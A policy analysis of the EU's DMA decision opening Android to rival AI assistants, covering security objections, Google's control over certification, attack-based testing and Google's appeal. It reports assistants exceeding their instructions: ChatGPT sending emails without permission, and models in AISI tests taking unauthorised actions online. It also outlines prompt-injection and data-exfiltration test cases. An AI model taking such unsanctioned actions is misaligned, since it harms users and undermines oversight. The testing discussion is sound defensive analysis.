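Google prefers to let phone makers choose which assistants get deep access. Google's *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans* says assistants already use Android's capabilities safely and phone makers play a key part in vetting them. Assistants that phone makers don't choose run in a sandbox. This arrangement gives someone a reason to check each partner. But a customer who wants a different assistant has to accept that it will be less capable or buy another phone, and a small developer needs a deal with each manufacturer to get deep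 access.

### Are the objections about safety or competition?

In *Google and Apple's Anti-DMA Lobbying Strategy Goes All-in on Security and Privacy*, Colville (2026) argues that the two companies cite security to protect their market power. Colville works for the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against corporate concentration, and wrote three weeks before the final decision. He describes a privacy conference in Brussels where Apple attacked the Commission's plans for Android as "a privacy and security disaster". Apple competes with Google, but the Commission could make similar demands of the iPhone.

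He asks why Apple allows other companies' AI systems on its Mac computers if they are too dangerous for its phones, and why iPhones cannot let users control what each assistant can access. For decades, outside software has been able to change how desktop computers work without causing the systemic breakdown that Apple and Google imply. Spyware has repeatedly got into closed app stores, and researchers have found weaknesses in Gemini.

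The desktop comparison has limits. Open computers have had plenty of malware, and an assistant that reads hidden instructions in an email is a newer kind of risk than a program somebody chose to install. Colville accepts that openness will give attackers more opportunities. His main demand is that regulators and independent experts judge the risks, rather than companies with a stake in the answer. Bologa agrees that regulators should test the companies' claims but adds that the test must be able to confirm an objection as well as reject it. Google, for example, is probably right about the opt-out even though it has a commercial motive.

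Bruegel (2026), writing before the decision, supports giving AI services operating-system access equivalent to the gatekeeper's own. It says the DMA applies such duties in advance, whereas ordinary competition cases can take a decade to produce a remedy. This is a good argument for acting early, especially if people stick with one assistant, but it doesn't show how much checking an assistant needs before getting access.

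*The DMA Compliance Trap* (April 2026), from EPICENTER, a network of free-market think tanks, proposed tiers of access. It also proposed letting assistants request system-level access, with users making an informed and reversible choice to grant or refuse it. The final decision includes both tiers and user consent, so it moved some way towards this proposal.

However, critics who worry about security disagree about consent. EPICENTER wants to make the user's choice central again, while Google objects to the opt-out because it lets users choose an uncertified assistant. Ashwini Rao, a security company founder whom Kleidermacher and Liderman quote, warns of "consent fatigue", in which people approve request after request without thinking. An agent may need many approvals during a long task, so consent seems better suited to deciding whether an assistant may read a calendar at all than to catching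 one dangerous step out of thirty.

### How much control does Google get back?

Wolters Kluwer's complaint is almost the opposite of Google's. The April draft had no such certification scheme. The final version applies it to the features that let a rival assistant perceive and act, which is where the assistant most needs to match Gemini. Google will fill in the details of the conditions. Google also approves the independent certifiers, can revoke certificates and appoints the body that hears appeals, according to Wolters Kluwer's reading.

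A company that chooses the certifiers and can withdraw their certificates has considerable oversight. That is hard to reconcile with Kleidermacher and Liderman's statement that the outside certifiers work "without any oversight by Google or device manufacturers". They may mean that Google cannot review each approval before it takes effect, since they ask for the final say over every certificate.

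The conditions are also hard to measure. "Adequately hardened" has no numerical threshold, unlike the published signal limit that American phone regulators could check a device against. Wolters Kluwer expects people will have to judge such conditions case by case, which is slower and less consistent than an automatic check. It also cites past false alarms from Google's automated tools against harmful apps as a reason to worry about suspensions.

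The scheme does not fit well with the Commission's decision on Apple, in which it rejected trust as a test. Asking whether a developer keeps up with new vulnerabilities comes close to asking whether Google should trust it. Wolters Kluwer thinks the most likely explanation is that the Commission considers AI agents riskier than watches. That distinction seems reasonable, because a watch that shows notifications can do much less damage than software that operates a banking app. But the Commission was interpreting the same integrity exception in both decisions, and Apple will presumably ask for similar powers over assistants on iPhones.

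Groups that favour openness wanted Google to have less control. In June, FSFE's *DMA* (2026) asked for developers to have access without Google's verification requirements, and for users to be able to remove AI features completely. Developers got access without those requirements for six features, and for all 11 on a phone whose owner opts out.

Outsiders will also find it harder to see how Google uses its powers. The April draft would have required Google to supply public versions of five kinds of progress report, including monthly ones. Under the final decision, Google must automatically supply a public version only of the final report on each feature, and of the others when the Commission asks. Wolters Kluwer compares this to replacing fire alarms with police patrols. Competitors and researchers can use public reports to raise the alarm themselves, but without those reports the Commission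 has to look for problems.

The final decision is also less specific about interfaces. For wake words, the draft would have required Google to create or open an API for enrolling another company's sound model, while the decision requires only "the ability to enrol" one. This lets Google change its design as the technology changes, but it makes equal treatment harder to verify, because investigators may have to compare how assistants behave instead of checking a documented interface. A monitoring firm would face the same difficulty if a feature it relied on worked differently after an update. Google must still document its solutions and let developers test them before release.

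### Testing assistants against real attacks

Bologa offers a way to make the conditions more concrete. An assistant that has to rearrange a meeting would face three tests:

- The invitation contains malicious instructions.
- Somebody tries to make the assistant send data to a service the user has not approved.
- The user withdraws permission to read the calendar.

The results would show which safeguards worked, but only the certifiers and the Commission would see sensitive details. Google's assistant would take the same tests. A competitor that failed could cite a specific result in its appeal, and Google could not exclude it on reputation alone.

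Such tests still need a pass mark. If an assistant receives 300 malicious invitations and obeys none, its true failure rate is probably below 1%, but an attacker who sent 100,000 similar invitations might still hijack up to about 1,000 assistants. Using Gemini's result as the pass mark would be fair in principle. But with 300 attempts each, the difference between three failures for Gemini and six for a competitor could easily be due to chance, so the certifier would need many more attempts. It would also have to change the attacks regularly, or developers would train their assistants to pass the known ones.

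Early evidence suggests that assistants can exceed their instructions. Bologa cites a researcher who reported in *Nature* that ChatGPT, after being told to "continue", sent emails from the researcher's account without explicit permission. In AISI's cyber tests, models took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Those tests used deliberately weakened safeguards, so they don't show how an ordinary phone assistant would behave, but they are a reason to test whether an assistant stays within its task when nobody is attacking it.

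The Commission's AI Office has sent information requests under the AI Act to more than 30 AI companies, and Bologa wants the competition officials to use what the office learns. That would be sensible, because the people who understand AI failures and those who oversee access to Android work on separate laws. Publishing each certified assistant's results in a form that customers can compare would also be useful, since the tests will already have been paid for.

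### Google's appeal

Google has appealed both of the Commission's July decisions, the Android one and one that requires it to share anonymised search data with competing search engines, including AI chatbots that offer search. Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data* reports that Google confirmed both appeals, although the headline of Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026) mentions only the data-sharing decision. Digital Policy Alert lists the Android case as T-639/26, brought on 28 September 2026, in which Google asks the EU's General Court to annul the decision in full or in part.

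Google argues that Android is already open to other services. *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes a statement in which Google says the decisions will "weaken vital security protections on Android". The court could in theory strike down one part, such as the opt-out, and leave the rest.

The appeal does not by itself suspend Google's duties. The decision is binding, although the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) notes that proceedings of this kind do not lead to fines. Google could be fined in a separate case if it failed to comply. Google's draft terms for certification are due on 1 February 2027. Because such appeals often take years, Google will probably have to open the features before it knows whether the decision stands.
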